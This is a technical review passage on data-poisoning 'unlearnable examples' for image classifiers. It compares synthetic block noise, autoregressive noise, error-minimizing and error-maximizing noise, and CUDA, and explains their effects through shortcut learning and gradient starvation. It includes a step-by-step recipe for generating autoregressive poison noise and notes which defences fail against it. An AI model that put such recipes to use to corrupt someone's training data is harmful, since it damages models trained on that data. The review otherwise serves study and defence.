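Most of these figures are within a few points of Huang and colleagues' results for error-minimizing noise on the same networks and datasets. On CIFAR-10, the synthetic perturbations were stronger against all four victims. VGG-11 was again the least affected on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. There was no surrogate here, so the reason can't be that VGG-11 shared fewer features with it, as seemed to be the case when the noise came from a ResNet-18. The cause is more likely to be VGG-11 itself or how people train it. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained VGG with a tenth of the learning rate they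 used for the other networks.

On CIFAR-10, the synthetic perturbations reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy more than five of the six existing methods that Yu and colleagues compared. The synthetic patterns left the network with 13.5% accuracy, compared with 28.8% for DeepConfuse and 33.3% for NTGA. Only Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing noise reduced accuracy further, to below chance. The synthetic patterns are random blocks that contain no features of other classes, so it isn't obvious how they could push accuracy that low.

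Other experiments show more directly that victims rely on the pattern. Yu and colleagues poisoned only one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The victim correctly classified 94.7% of clean test images from the nine clean classes but only 2.7% from the poisoned class, so it seems to have learned to give that label only when the pattern was present. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes a test that added perturbations from randomly chosen images to other images, often of a different class. A ResNet-18 trained on the synthetic perturbations predicted the perturbation's label about 94% of the time, whatever the photograph showed.

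Yu and colleagues also tried the method on WebFace, which contains face photographs of 10,575 people, and poisoned the images of 50 of them. An Inception-ResNet, another convolutional design, recognized those 50 people in 13.6% of clean test images, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. Huang and colleagues had lowered accuracy to about 16% in the same setting, but they needed photographs of another 100 people to compute their noise.

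### Why such a faint pattern can stand out

Suppose a poisoner gives each class $c$ one random pattern $v_c$, in which each of the 3,072 pixel values goes up or down by 8/255. Its squared length is

$$\|v_c\|^2 = 3072\times\left(\tfrac{8}{255}\right)^2\approx 3.02,$$

so its length is about 1.74. Now train a linear classifier by logistic regression. An image $x$ gets a score of $w_c\cdot x$ for class $c$, where $w_c$ holds that class's weights. If all weights start at zero, every class gets a probability of one in ten. With equally common classes and a learning rate $\eta$, the first gradient step over the whole training set gives

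$$w_c=\frac{\eta}{10}\Big[(\mu_c-\bar\mu)+(v_c-\bar v)\Big].$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average clean image in class $c$, $\bar\mu$ is the average over all classes and $\bar v$ is the average of the ten patterns. The first bracket is what the classifier would learn from clean data, such as the blue backgrounds common in pictures of ships. The second bracket comes from the poison, so the new weights already point partly along the class's pattern.

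Consider a poisoned image from class $c$ and some wrong class $k$. Leaving out the common factor $\eta/10$, the pattern raises the correct class's lead over the wrong one by

$$(v_c-v_k)\cdot v_c=\|v_c\|^2-v_k\cdot v_c\approx 3.02.$$

The last term is close to zero because two random patterns agree at about half of the positions and disagree at the rest.

The photograph also affects this lead, because the same pattern weights multiply its pixels. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between two patterns has a length of about 2.46, so the photograph's contribution typically varies by about $0.25\times2.46\approx0.61$ from image to image. The boost from the pattern is about five times as large and is the same for every image in the class.

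The pattern has length 1.74, which is large compared with how much photographs typically vary along a random direction, about 0.25. A typical photograph is about 14 units from the average image, or eight times the length of the pattern, but most of that distance lies along a few smooth directions, such as overall brightness.

Photographs vary a great deal along the directions that separate the average images, so the first bracket in the formula can be large but is often wrong. After one step, it may still outweigh the pattern's part of the score. Further steps should strengthen the pattern's part because the pattern helps with every training image, but this calculation can't show how quickly a deep network would come to rely on it.

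Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, tested patterns of this kind on real images. They used the ten patterns directly as the weights of a linear classifier, without any training, and it sorted 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images correctly. They also proved that a dataset of $N$ images in $C$ classes, poisoned with random patterns of $\pm\epsilon$, is linearly separable with probability at least

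$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

The quantity $d\epsilon^2$ is the squared length of the pattern, so the same faint change is easier to detect in a larger image. For CIFAR-10, the bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing, so the evidence comes from the experiment. With the same $N$, $C$ and $\epsilon$, the squared length would have to exceed about 249 for the bound to guarantee anything, which would require colour images roughly 290 pixels wide.

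Much weaker patterns also help a linear classifier predict the label. Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images with sample-wise error-minimizing noise at several budgets. Accuracy was 46.5% on clean images, 76.6% at a budget of 1/255, 93.2% at 2/255 and 99.9% at 4/255. A trained classifier can reach these accuracies because its weights can avoid the directions in which photographs vary most.

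Natural images also contain useful information in directions where they vary little. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows that networks can still classify CIFAR-10 images accurately after the images are projected onto directions that hold only a tiny share of the dataset's variance. Even a very small signal can therefore be useful to a network. But an added pattern may have to compete with the real features in those directions.

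The synthetic pattern may stand out partly through differences in colour. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, converting the images to grey raised a ResNet-18's accuracy with the synthetic perturbations from 23.9% to 82.8%, close to the 88.8% it reached with clean grey images. This is probably because photographs vary more in brightness than in colour, so a pattern is harder to pick out once only brightness remains. Error-minimizing noise also lost its effect in grey, with accuracy rising from 24.8% to 89.2%, but targeted error-maximizing noise kept its effect, with accuracy staying at about 19%. In this respect, error-minimizing noise behaves more like the random blocks than like the other surrogate-made poison.

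### Is separability common, sufficient or necessary?

The linear fits are good evidence that separability is common among strong poisons. Separability appears across several methods with different objectives, and changing the surrogate's activation function doesn't remove it.

Linear separability alone is not enough for a poison to work, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a sufficient condition. Their perturbations without patches were also separable, but did not work on victim models trained with crops and flips. Class-wise random noise is separable as long as no two classes have the same pattern, yet it did little harm to VGG-19 and EfficientNet in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. Those tests used a somewhat tighter perturbation budget than Yu and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference. The experiments do support the narrower claim that separable patterns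 made of large, flat patches are enough to poison several convolutional networks.

None of these experiments shows that separability is necessary, since strong poisons could all be separable without needing to be. The way to test this is to look for a strong poison that isn't separable. The autoregressive perturbations are a candidate, because a linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of them.

The main problem for the surrogate account is that the synthetic perturbations transfer at all. Their transfer shows that a poisoner doesn't need learned features of natural images, but it doesn't show that poisons made with a surrogate transfer for the same reason as random blocks. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* provides a closer test because it keeps the surrogate but makes it a simple linear classifier.

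Every victim in Yu and colleagues' main tables is a convolutional network, and so is the Inception-ResNet in the face experiment. Convolutional filters may make a network especially sensitive to flat patches, so these results can't show whether almost any network would learn such a pattern or only convolutional ones.

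## Whether networks learn the added pattern first

A poisoned photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a network could learn to recognize both the dog and the added pattern. The shortcut account has to explain why it learns only the pattern. The usual explanation is that networks learn simple features before complicated ones, and that once a simple feature predicts every training label, little error remains to drive further learning. If this holds for most architectures, it would also help explain why poisons transfer, because the poisoner would only need to add a feature simpler than those that identify a dog.

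### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between classes needs if a classifier uses only that feature and makes as few errors as possible. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie above some threshold and all the negative ones below it. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces. By this measure, a linearly separable perturbation is as simple as a feature can be.

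Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced one feature's values with those from randomly chosen examples and left the rest unchanged. If accuracy fell to chance, the network had depended on that feature. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the simplest feature, even when the dataset had one simple feature and 249 complicated ones.

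They also tried this with images, by stacking a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one picture. One class paired a zero with an automobile, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the photographs at random had almost no effect on their outputs, but swapping the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. A GoogLeNet trained only on the photographs reached 95.4%, so the photographs alone were enough to train a good classifier.

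In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complicated features allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the simple one and stayed at about 95%. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one three-band feature and many pure-noise inputs. After a few gradient steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the banded feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the banded feature barely move from their random starting values.

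These results are only partly comparable to poisoning. The digit is fully visible and has its own half of the image, whereas a poison is faint and lies on top of the photograph. Counting boundary pieces also does not measure how hard it is for a network to extract a feature from the image.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which a complicated rule is worth using only if it makes the labels much easier to predict. The theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as training data grows, and experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark support this. More poisoned data probably wouldn't help someone training on a fully poisoned dataset, because the added pattern already predicts every label and recognizing the objects in the images wouldn't improve the predictions. Clean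 images would help, because they lack the pattern and the network would need other features to predict their labels.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a network that learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly. The network was trained on Waterbirds, which has two classes of unequal size, and it began by assigning every image to the larger class. That explanation for the order of learning doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10, where the classes are equal in size. But the result means that researchers have to measure the order rather than assume it.

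### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term gradient starvation for what happens to the remaining features once a network has learned one that works. For two classes, let the margin $m$ be the network's score in favour of the correct label. The logistic loss and the size of its slope are

$$\ell(m)=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),\qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

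The slope multiplies everything an image contributes to the gradient, including the signals for features unrelated to the shortcut. The slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and drops to about 0.0067 if the network learns a shortcut that raises the margin to 5. The weights that might have come to detect a dog's ears then receive about a 75th of their original training signal.

With ten classes, the corresponding factor is one minus the probability that the network gives the correct label, which starts at 0.9. If the correct class leads each of the other nine by 5, the factor falls to about 0.057, a 16-fold reduction. A lead of 10 reduces it about 2,200-fold. The signal never reaches zero, so starvation slows the learning of other features but doesn't make it impossible. Likewise, a network that had already learned to recognize dogs confidently would receive little signal for learning the pattern.

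Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs by brightening every dog and darkening every cat. The trained network classified 100% of test images correctly when they were altered the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The brightness change was in effect a visible, two-class version of a class-wise poison, three years before Huang and colleagues published theirs.

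They also showed, under strong simplifying assumptions, that common features hinder the learning of rare ones. Suppose one feature appears in every image of a class and another in only a tenth of them. When the network is 99.99% confident about images that contain only the common feature, it is at most 72% confident about an input that contains only the rare one. A poisoner's pattern is like the common feature because it appears in every image of its class, whereas a natural feature such as floppy ears appears in only some pictures of dogs.

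Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and let $z_j^*$ be the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

which means that strengthening the first feature weakens the network's final response to the second. They proved that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when there are two classes, the network is so wide that its output is almost linear in its weights, and the training images couple the two features slightly.

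If large margins cause the starvation, keeping them small should let the network learn more. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in 80–90% of training images but was usually misleading in the test images. Normal training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and adding a penalty for large outputs raised it to 68.4%. Because some labels were wrong, no classifier could be expected to exceed 75%. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colours, but it also learned the shapes. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

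Gradient starvation explains why a network might keep relying on the feature it learns first, but not which feature that is. For a poison, this depends on whether the network learns the added pattern faster than the content of the photographs.

### How quickly networks fit different poisons

In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each. They measured speed by the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, and a loss of 0.5 means giving the correct label a probability of about 61%. For almost 85% of the poisons, the loss fell below 0.5 by epoch 10. The researchers compared this speed with the network's peak accuracy, which is its highest clean test accuracy during training.

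The network reached lower peak accuracy when trained on poisons that it fitted faster. The table gives results for some of these poisons, in percent. A regions poison gives each class one pattern made of flat coloured patches. With four regions, each patch covers a quarter of the image, and with 1,024, each patch is a single pixel, so the poison is class-wise random noise.

| Poison | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
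|---|---|---|
| Four regions | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| 16 regions | 24.5 | 20.3 |
| 64 regions | 33.2 | 13.0 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 33.2 | 19.2 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| 128 regions | 44.3 | 12.2 |
| Error-maximizing, 250 steps | 57.3 | 8.2 |
| 1,024 regions (random noise) | 66.6 | 11.6 |
| One region | 75.8 | 74.8 |

Networks can reach similar final accuracies after very different training histories. Four-region noise and random noise both leave the network close to chance, but it becomes a fairly good classifier earlier in training only with random noise. Error-maximizing noise gives the lowest final accuracy in the table, yet the network reaches 57.3% around epoch 8. A victim who stopped training then would have a model seven times as accurate as the final one, but would need some clean images to know when to stop.

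The regions poisons also show that linear separability doesn't determine how much a network learns from the photographs. The patterns with 4 and 1,024 regions are both separable and have the same 8/255 budget, but their peak accuracies differ by 42 points. Large patches survive random crops much better than single-pixel noise, which probably explains much of the gap. Patches can also be too large. A one-region pattern tints the whole picture by moving each of three colour values up or down, which gives only eight tints for ten classes, so some classes must share one.

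Gradient starvation predicts the link between speed and peak accuracy, since a network whose training loss falls quickly has less time to learn from the photographs. But the training loss doesn't show what the network used to lower it. When a poison is weak, the network has to learn from the photographs to fit the training set, which takes longer and also produces high clean accuracy. Some of the correlation may therefore come from comparing strong poisons with weak ones.

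### What the network's features contain

By the end of training, networks can depend almost entirely on the added pattern. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports results for ResNet-18 networks trained on autoregressive and four-region noise. When researchers added the matching pattern to new test images, the networks got 100% and 99.99% right, respectively. With another class's pattern, they got 0% and 0.25% right. These results don't show whether the networks had learned anything from the photographs earlier, or whether they still had useful features that their outputs no longer reflected.

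Researchers can answer both questions by retraining a network's final layer. In a ResNet-18, this layer is a linear classifier that acts on 512 features computed by the earlier layers. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained networks on poisoned data for 60 epochs and saved a copy after each epoch. In each copy, they froze the earlier layers and fitted a new final layer to 5,000 clean training images. If the features distinguish dogs from cats, the new layer can use them even if the old layer had attached the wrong labels.

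The next table gives the highest clean test accuracy, in percent, obtained from any saved copy. The first row is for networks with random weights, whose features already contain some information about the image.

| Training data | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 36.0 | 35.7 | 48.1 |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 70.0 | 64.7 | 71.7 |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.8 | 72.1 | 62.2 |
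| Autoregressive | 58.7 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| NTGA | 57.1 | 56.0 | 61.2 |
| Four regions | 48.1 | 43.3 | 48.7 |
| Synthetic separable | 43.3 | 40.9 | 58.2 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 39.6 | 37.8 | 41.1 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 34.1 | 30.5 | 36.3 |

Each poisoned result is the best of 60 saved copies, so a gain of three or four points over random weights means little. By that standard, a ResNet-18 learns almost nothing useful from images with error-minimizing noise, and the class-wise version leaves its features slightly worse than random ones. On CIFAR-100, however, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 16.1% accuracy from networks trained on sample-wise error-minimizing noise, about twice the 8.1% from random weights.

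With autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise, a ResNet-18 learns useful features in the first few epochs but loses them as training continues. With targeted error-maximizing noise and NTGA, the features improve throughout training. The last saved copy of the network trained on the error-maximizing poison still reaches nearly 70% accuracy after retraining, although its accuracy had fallen below chance before that.

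Fowl and colleagues' tests suggest that error-maximizing perturbations contain real features of the wrong class. If so, a new final layer can correct the labels attached to those features, which would explain the error-maximizing result. The fall from 57.3% to 8.2% in the speed study was therefore probably a change in how the network used its features, not a loss of them. Retraining the final layer can't show how many of the network's features came from the perturbations and how many from the underlying photographs.

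Autoregressive noise affected the other two convolutional networks differently. VGG-16 gained only 1.3 points over random weights, and GoogLeNet did 8 points worse than random weights. The early phase of useful learning seen in ResNet-18 therefore depends on the network as well as the noise. With synthetic separable perturbations the order was reversed, and GoogLeNet kept more useful features than ResNet-18. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also ran the test on a vision transformer, which did better than random weights on every poison.

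*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) also describes an early period, which it calls a "golden window" for the victim, when networks learn from both the photographs and the perturbations. After this period, they learn mainly from the perturbations. Guiding the early layers towards the content of the photographs did more to prevent this shift than guiding the later layers, because wrong signals from early layers can corrupt the output of later layers that are otherwise sound.

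### Comparing the gradients from clean and poisoned images

A third way to look for the takeover is to compare the directions in which poisoned and clean images would change a network's weights. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports this comparison for ResNet-18 networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. For each small batch, the researchers computed the average gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, once for the poisoned images and once for their clean originals, and measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

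If $L_c$ is the loss on clean images and $L_p$ the loss on poisoned ones, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned images changes the clean loss by about

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta L_c\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_p\|\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the gradients. When the cosine is close to 1, learning from poisoned images also lowers the clean loss. When it is close to zero, the step has almost no effect on the clean loss. The table gives the average cosine in selected epochs, with epoch 0 showing the value before training.

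| Epoch | Error-minimizing | Synthetic separable | NTGA | Error-maximizing | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 7 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.44 |
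| 10 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

With error-minimizing noise, the cosine similarity between the two gradients drops within the first epoch and is about zero by the second, though it rises slightly afterwards. With autoregressive noise, the similarity stays close to 1 through epoch 4 and doesn't reach zero until epoch 10. This matches the retraining results for ResNet-18, where the network learned useful features in the first few epochs with autoregressive noise but almost none with error-minimizing noise.

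A cosine near 1 shows that the perturbations hardly affect the direction of training, but not that the network is learning to recognize objects. Early in training, a network may give nearly the same output for every image. The average gradient would then mostly reflect the mix of labels in the batch, which is the same for the clean and poisoned copies.

A cosine near zero is also ambiguous, because the network could be learning the pattern or could have nearly stopped learning. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, and gradient starvation is mainly a claim about length. Once the network fits the poisoned images, their gradient should be short, and its direction may depend on a few images the network still gets wrong. With millions of weights, two unrelated directions are almost always close to orthogonal, so the cosine could be near zero in either case.

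The cosine can be low while the network is still learning useful features. With the error-maximizing poison, it is close to zero by epoch 10, but in the retraining experiments the features kept improving long after that. The clean gradient is computed over the whole network, including the final layer, so it also reflects the wrong labels that the network has learned to assign to those features.

### Which poisons networks learn first

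A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise learns the pattern first. The gradients separate almost immediately, clean accuracy never rises much above a third, and retraining finds few useful features at any stage. The same is probably true of the synthetic separable perturbations, although GoogLeNet's retraining result suggests that they don't prevent every network from learning useful features. Four-region noise also seems to take effect early, but its peak accuracy and retraining results show that the network learns a little from the photographs.

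Autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise displace what a ResNet-18 has already learned. Gradient starvation is consistent with this if the early image features are too weak to give large margins. A network that classifies about 60% of images correctly still has large errors on the rest, which provide a strong signal to learn the pattern. Once the pattern predicts every label, little gradient remains to maintain the image features, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, may help erase them.

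With error-maximizing noise, the network keeps learning useful features but attaches the wrong labels to them, so neither description fits. NTGA may work similarly, since the features a network learns from it also improve throughout training.

A poison can therefore be strong without being the first thing a network learns. Slow learning may still make a poison less reliable across architectures, because another network might not learn the pattern before training ends. This could partly explain why class-wise random noise did so little harm to VGG-19 and EfficientNet. ResNet-18 is also slow to learn autoregressive noise, which makes that noise a test of this explanation.

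## Whether the pattern has to be linearly separable

Autoregressive noise transfers well even though ResNet-18 is slow to learn it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with this noise, under an L2 budget of 1, and the networks' accuracy on clean test images was between 9.2% and 15.2%. VGG-19 reached 12.4% and EfficientNet 13.5%, whereas class-wise random noise had left both above 80%. So slow learning can't fully explain why random noise did so little harm to those two networks.

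Autoregressive noise is also a problem for the shortcut account as Yu and colleagues stated it, because a linear classifier can't sort this noise by class. Either the account is wrong about this poison, or a pattern can be simple in ways other than being linearly separable.

### Making autoregressive noise

An autoregressive process produces a sequence in which each number is a weighted sum of the $p$ numbers before it:

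$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_px_{t-p}$$

Most versions also add a little randomness at every step. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left that out, so the coefficients $\beta$ and the starting values determine the whole sequence. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, they used a two-dimensional version:

1. Take an empty grid of 36 by 36 cells. Fill the first two rows and the first two columns with random numbers from a normal distribution.
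2. Place a three-by-three window in the top left corner, where eight of its nine cells already contain numbers. Multiply each of the eight by the class's coefficient for that position, add up the products and write the sum in the bottom right cell.
3. Slide the window one cell to the right and repeat, row by row, until the grid is full.
4. Cut off the first four rows and columns. This removes the random start and leaves a 32-by-32 pattern.
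5. Do the same for the other two colour channels, each with its own eight coefficients. Scale the result to an L2 length of 1 and add it to a photograph of that class.

Every image gets a new random start, so no two perturbations in a class are the same. They share only the rule that relates each pixel to its neighbours.

To find the rules, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues drew coefficients at random and scaled each set of eight to add up to 1. They threw out sets that made the numbers grow without limit and sets too similar to one already chosen. The search took about 11 hours on a single processor and used neither photographs nor a surrogate. The same ten classes of rules also worked on other datasets. ResNet-18's accuracy was 6.8% on SVHN and 11.7% on STL-10, a ten-class dataset of larger photographs.

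### A filter that cancels the noise

Take the coefficients of a rule, put −1 after them and use the result as a filter. On any stretch of noise made with that rule, the filter gives exactly zero:

$$\beta_px_{t-p}+\dots+\beta_1x_{t-1}-x_t=0$$

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues state this as a lemma. The proof is short because the last number in the window is defined as the weighted sum of the others.

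Suppose each number in class A is the average of the two before it. Starting from 4 and 0, the sequence is 4, 0, 2, 1, 1.5. The matching filter is (0.5, 0.5, −1). On the first three numbers it gives 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, and on the next three it gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Starting from 0 and 8, the sequence is 0, 8, 4, 6, 5, and the filter again gives zero everywhere. Now suppose each number in class B is 1.5 times the previous one minus half the one before that. Starting from 4 and 0, the sequence is 4, 0, −2, −3, −3.5, and class A's filter gives 4, 2 and 1. An output of zero therefore identifies the class, whatever the starting numbers were.

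Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this to build a three-layer convolutional network by hand, for noise in a single colour channel. The first layer has ten three-by-three filters, one for each class, and replaces negative responses with zero. The second layer keeps each filter's largest response over its 900 positions, which is zero for the matching filter and almost always positive for the others. The last layer subtracts each of these numbers from 1, so the matching class gets the highest score. The network correctly classified 5,000 perturbations from each of ten rules without any training.

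This test used the noise alone. In a poisoned photograph, the edges of objects also produce large responses, and a network that takes the maximum would mostly detect the edges. The filters still give zero on flat areas such as a clear sky, because their coefficients add up to 1, so the noise should be easiest to detect there. The hand-built network proves that a very small convolutional network can contain a rule for recognizing the noise, but only the poisoning experiments show that trained networks learn such a rule from photographs.

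The lemma also helps explain why the noise survives random crops without the flat patches that Yu and colleagues needed. A crop moves the noise, but the filter still gives zero at every position. A flip changes the rule, so a network would need a second, mirrored filter for each class. Stronger augmentation with Cutout, CutMix or Mixup made no difference, and a ResNet-18 reached between 11% and 12% accuracy.

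### Why a linear classifier fails

A strong poison doesn't need linearly separable perturbations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear classifier to autoregressive perturbations, and it got only 39.6% of its own training examples right. The same kind of classifier got 53.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached just 13.8% accuracy on clean test images. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the linear fit in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* and got 42.1%, so the finding seems solid.

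The low figure follows from how the noise is made. If every starting number changes sign, every number in the perturbation changes sign too. Positive and negative starts are equally likely, so a perturbation $\delta$ and its negative $-\delta$ are equally likely to occur in the same class. A linear classifier gives class $c$ the score $w_c\cdot\delta+b_c$, where $b_c$ is a constant. To choose class $c$ over class $k$ for both perturbations, it would need

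$$(w_c-w_k)\cdot\delta+(b_c-b_k)>0\quad\text{and}\quad-(w_c-w_k)\cdot\delta+(b_c-b_k)>0.$$

Adding the two conditions gives $b_c>b_k$. Only the class with the largest constant can satisfy this against every other class. For each of the other nine classes, the classifier can correctly classify at most one perturbation in each such pair. Its accuracy on new perturbations therefore can't exceed $(1+9\times\tfrac12)/10=55\%$, however long it trains. The hand-built network avoids this limit because replacing negative numbers with zero and taking a maximum are nonlinear.

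### Finding and removing linear patterns in the images

Victims have only the poisoned images. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to these images, error-minimizing noise was easy to find, but error-maximizing noise and NTGA were not. On images with autoregressive noise, the classifier was 54.0% accurate, about the same as on clean images.

The NTGA result is doubtful. The classifier scored only 31.5% on those images, well below its score on clean ones, even though NTGA's perturbations are perfectly separable. Zhu and colleagues got 95.0%.

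The test that removed the synthetic block pattern supports the higher number. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also ran it on other poisons, each time removing the ten directions in a linear classifier's weights from every image:

$$x_r=x-QQ^{\top}x$$

The columns of $Q$ are ten perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the weights. The table gives the clean test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 trained on the projected images.

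| Training data | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4 | 90.2 |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.0 | 90.4 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.5 | 90.0 |
| Synthetic separable | 25.8 | 88.0 |
| Four regions | 10.3 | 86.9 |
| NTGA | 40.8 | 82.2 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.6 | 65.2 |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| Autoregressive | 13.8 | 13.0 |

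Projecting the linear classifier's ten weight directions out of the NTGA images doubles the victim's accuracy, which suggests that a linear classifier can find the NTGA pattern. The projection also removes nearly all the harm from class-wise poisons. It removes only part of the harm from sample-wise error-minimizing noise, although a linear classifier fits those images perfectly, so that noise must contain further useful structure outside the ten directions.

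Projection barely helps against error-maximizing noise, even though the perturbations are separable on their own. The linear classifier learned similar weights from the poisoned images and from clean ones, so it had mostly learned from the photographs rather than the perturbations. Linear separability of the perturbations is therefore a poor predictor of whether a victim could find and remove them.

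The symmetry argument predicts the autoregressive result, since the noise has no fixed direction to remove. But Zhu and colleagues report 84.7% for autoregressive noise after the same kind of projection, compared with 13.0% here, and don't discuss the difference. It may come from a side effect of the projection, which subtracts a weighted mixture of the classifier's weights from each photograph. If those weights are grainy, the subtraction adds a texture that could hide the noise. The linear fits, on which the two papers agree, are better evidence than the projection.

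### What greyscale and JPEG remove

Other transformations discard particular kinds of information, such as colour or fine detail. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports results for ResNet-18 networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images that had been converted to greyscale or compressed as JPEGs at several quality settings out of 100. The table shows clean test accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Unchanged | Grey | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 |
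|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5 | 88.8 | 91.0 | 87.9 | 83.9 |
| Error-minimizing | 24.8 | 89.2 | 25.8 | 55.1 | 80.9 |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 78.7 | 83.1 |
| Synthetic separable | 23.9 | 82.8 | 26.2 | 34.7 | 79.3 |
| NTGA | 30.2 | 70.6 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 74.6 |
| Autoregressive | 17.6 | 38.4 | 53.5 | 86.5 | 83.4 |

Compression and conversion to grey have nearly opposite effects on autoregressive noise and synthetic blocks. Even very light compression greatly weakens the autoregressive noise, probably because rounding disturbs the exact relation between neighbouring pixels that defines it. Flat blocks are much less sensitive to rounding. Converting to grey removes most of the effect of the blocks but only part of the effect of the autoregressive noise. The grey version mixes three colour channels that follow different rules, so no filter with a single class's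 coefficients would cancel it, but some regularity evidently remains.

*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* points out that JPEG is a poor tool for testing whether autoregressive noise sits in an image's high frequencies (fine detail) and synthetic blocks in its low ones. JPEG removes detail separately within each eight-by-eight block and treats brightness differently from colour, so it is hard to tell which frequencies mattered. The results do rule out the simpler idea that all strong poisons rely on the same visual property. Only some depend on colour, and only some depend on fine texture. Compression at quality 10 weakens all of them enough to bring the victim within ten points of its accuracy on clean images.

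### One changed pixel and class-wise blurring

Two other poisons drop the usual limit on how much a pixel may change. The one-pixel shortcut sets one pixel to the same value in every image of a class, chosen to differ as much as possible from the class's average. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* reports that the pixel changes by about 0.68 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than 20 times the usual limit of 8/255. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 15.4% test accuracy. A linear classifier fits the poisoned images perfectly, and removing its weight directions from the images raises the ResNet-18's accuracy to 87.9%, so this poison fits Yu and colleagues' account well.

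Convolution-based unlearnable data, or CUDA, is different because it adds no fixed pattern. The poisoner draws one random blur filter per class and blurs every image of the class with it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, describe this as multiplying the image by a matrix that depends on its class:

$$x'=A_yx,\qquad x'-x=(A_y-I)x$$

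Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. The change depends on the image, so there is no common pattern to subtract. Li and colleagues list orthogonal projection, greyscale and JPEG compression among the defences that fail against it.

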